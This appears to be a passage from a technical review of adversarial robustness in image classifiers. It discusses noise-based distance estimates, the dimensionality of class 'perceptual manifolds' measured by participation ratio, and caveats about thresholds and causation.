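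The formula is less reliable for individual images. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, it predicted a distance of 0.246 to the class "miniature poodle". An attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189, and an attack that could end in any class found an error at 0.024.

The fit for unaltered images is an empirical result that geometry alone doesn't guarantee. A classifier could label correctly only the points within 5.7 of an image. At σ = 0.1, it would mislabel about 1 per cent of noisy copies, because the length of the noise varies little and rarely exceeds 5.7. But the image's margin would be 5.7, much larger than a flat boundary would give at the same error rate. The good fit in real networks is therefore evidence that their boundaries are nearly flat at this scale, which agrees with the measurements in random subspaces.

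If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then by a theorem the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape is more robust at the same error rate. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so training would have to reduce the error rate in noise to move errors farther from noisy images. This is hard to do. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

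The relation also gives a quick check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several that had only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the check can miss real robustness. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is more robust to small ℓ∞ changes than a standard network, yet it was 78.2 per cent accurate in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9 per cent for the standard network. The check fails here because the network's pixel thresholds make its decision boundary far from flat.

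Robustness to noise doesn't extend to every kind of corruption. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy over a range of corruptions from 76.3 to 80.9 per cent, but lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog from 90.4 to 72.7 per cent.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measure the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to each class. They call this region the class's "perceptual manifold" and define it as the set of all valid images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this region has far too many dimensions, so it comes close to every image, including images of other classes.

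To sample the region, Salvatore and colleagues run gradient ascent from random noise up to a million times, as in their distance measurements, and compute the variances λ of the resulting images along their principal directions. The effective number of dimensions, called the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18, or 2. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. When there are many dimensions, this estimate needs far more samples than anyone can collect, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

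| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network's region | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks' regions | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

Among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were farther from the noise images. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the recognisable samples were horses, dogs and deer, and the regions for those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively.

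Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 on ImageNet. A standard network's regions had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. The regions of more robust networks again had fewer dimensions.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They defined a region as all images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the regions had more than 135,000 dimensions, and a string of random letters gave about the same result. But natural images typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a short caption, so the regions leave out most ordinary photographs and contain images that the search has pushed to an extreme score.

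### What the dimension measures

Strictly, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks, because a small enough change in any direction leaves an image inside its region. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and the other 3,062 have a variance of 0.0001, the ratio is 10.6, although the samples vary in every direction.

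The sampling method also ties the ratio to the distance. A million images of pure noise would give a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. The standard networks have almost the same ratios because gradient ascent barely changes the noise before it reaches 0.9. A short distance therefore produces a high ratio more or less automatically, so the two correlations with robustness are not independent.

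Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to support the link between dimension and distance. It treats the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in D dimensions. The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6, so the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance from a random image. The remaining directions contribute at most d/6, and less if the ellipsoid is large. For d = 3,060, the directions without width contribute only 2.

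The model gives little reason to expect more robustness from reducing 250 dimensions to 10, because the squared distance is already between 470 and 512 at d = 250 and is between 510 and 512 at d = 10. Moderate robustness also doesn't require a low participation ratio. A network from Wong and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, even though its ten classes had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016.

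With a fixed threshold, the lower confidence of robust networks may explain part of both the trend in dimensions and the extra distance. Suppose a two-class network gives a class a probability of 0.9 when that class's score leads by 2.2. If we halve all the scores, an image needs an original lead of 4.4 to reach 0.9. The region shrinks and moves farther from most images, but the decision boundary and every margin stay the same. Choosing a separate threshold for each network, such as its median confidence on test images, would reduce this problem.

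The isoperimetric inequality of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the threshold matters a lot. If a class's decision region fills a tenth of the cube, at least half of all noise images lie within 0.51 of it in ℓ2 distance, however robust the network is. Gradient ascent covered a distance of about 24 for the most robust networks. Either the classes occupy very unequal shares of the cube, or most of this distance lies between the decision boundary and the region of high confidence. Gradient ascent may also take a longer route than necessary.

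Random noise is also an unusual starting point, because robust accuracy concerns changes to natural images. Salvatore and colleagues checked whether this matters for the truck class by starting the search from natural images of other classes. The distances from these images were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and the two correlated strongly across networks. This supports using noise to rank the networks, at least for trucks.

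The distances don't measure the margin, because making a network confidently classify an image as a truck is much harder than making it give any wrong label. In Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network, an ℓ2 perturbation of 2 changed the label of 97 out of 100 test images.

The correlations also don't show whether smaller regions cause robustness. Adversarial training might make networks robust by shrinking these regions, or it might make them rely on larger visible patterns, which would both increase robustness and make the samples more alike. One could test this by training a network to reduce the participation ratio directly, without adversarial examples, and then measuring its robust accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran that kind of test for curvature.
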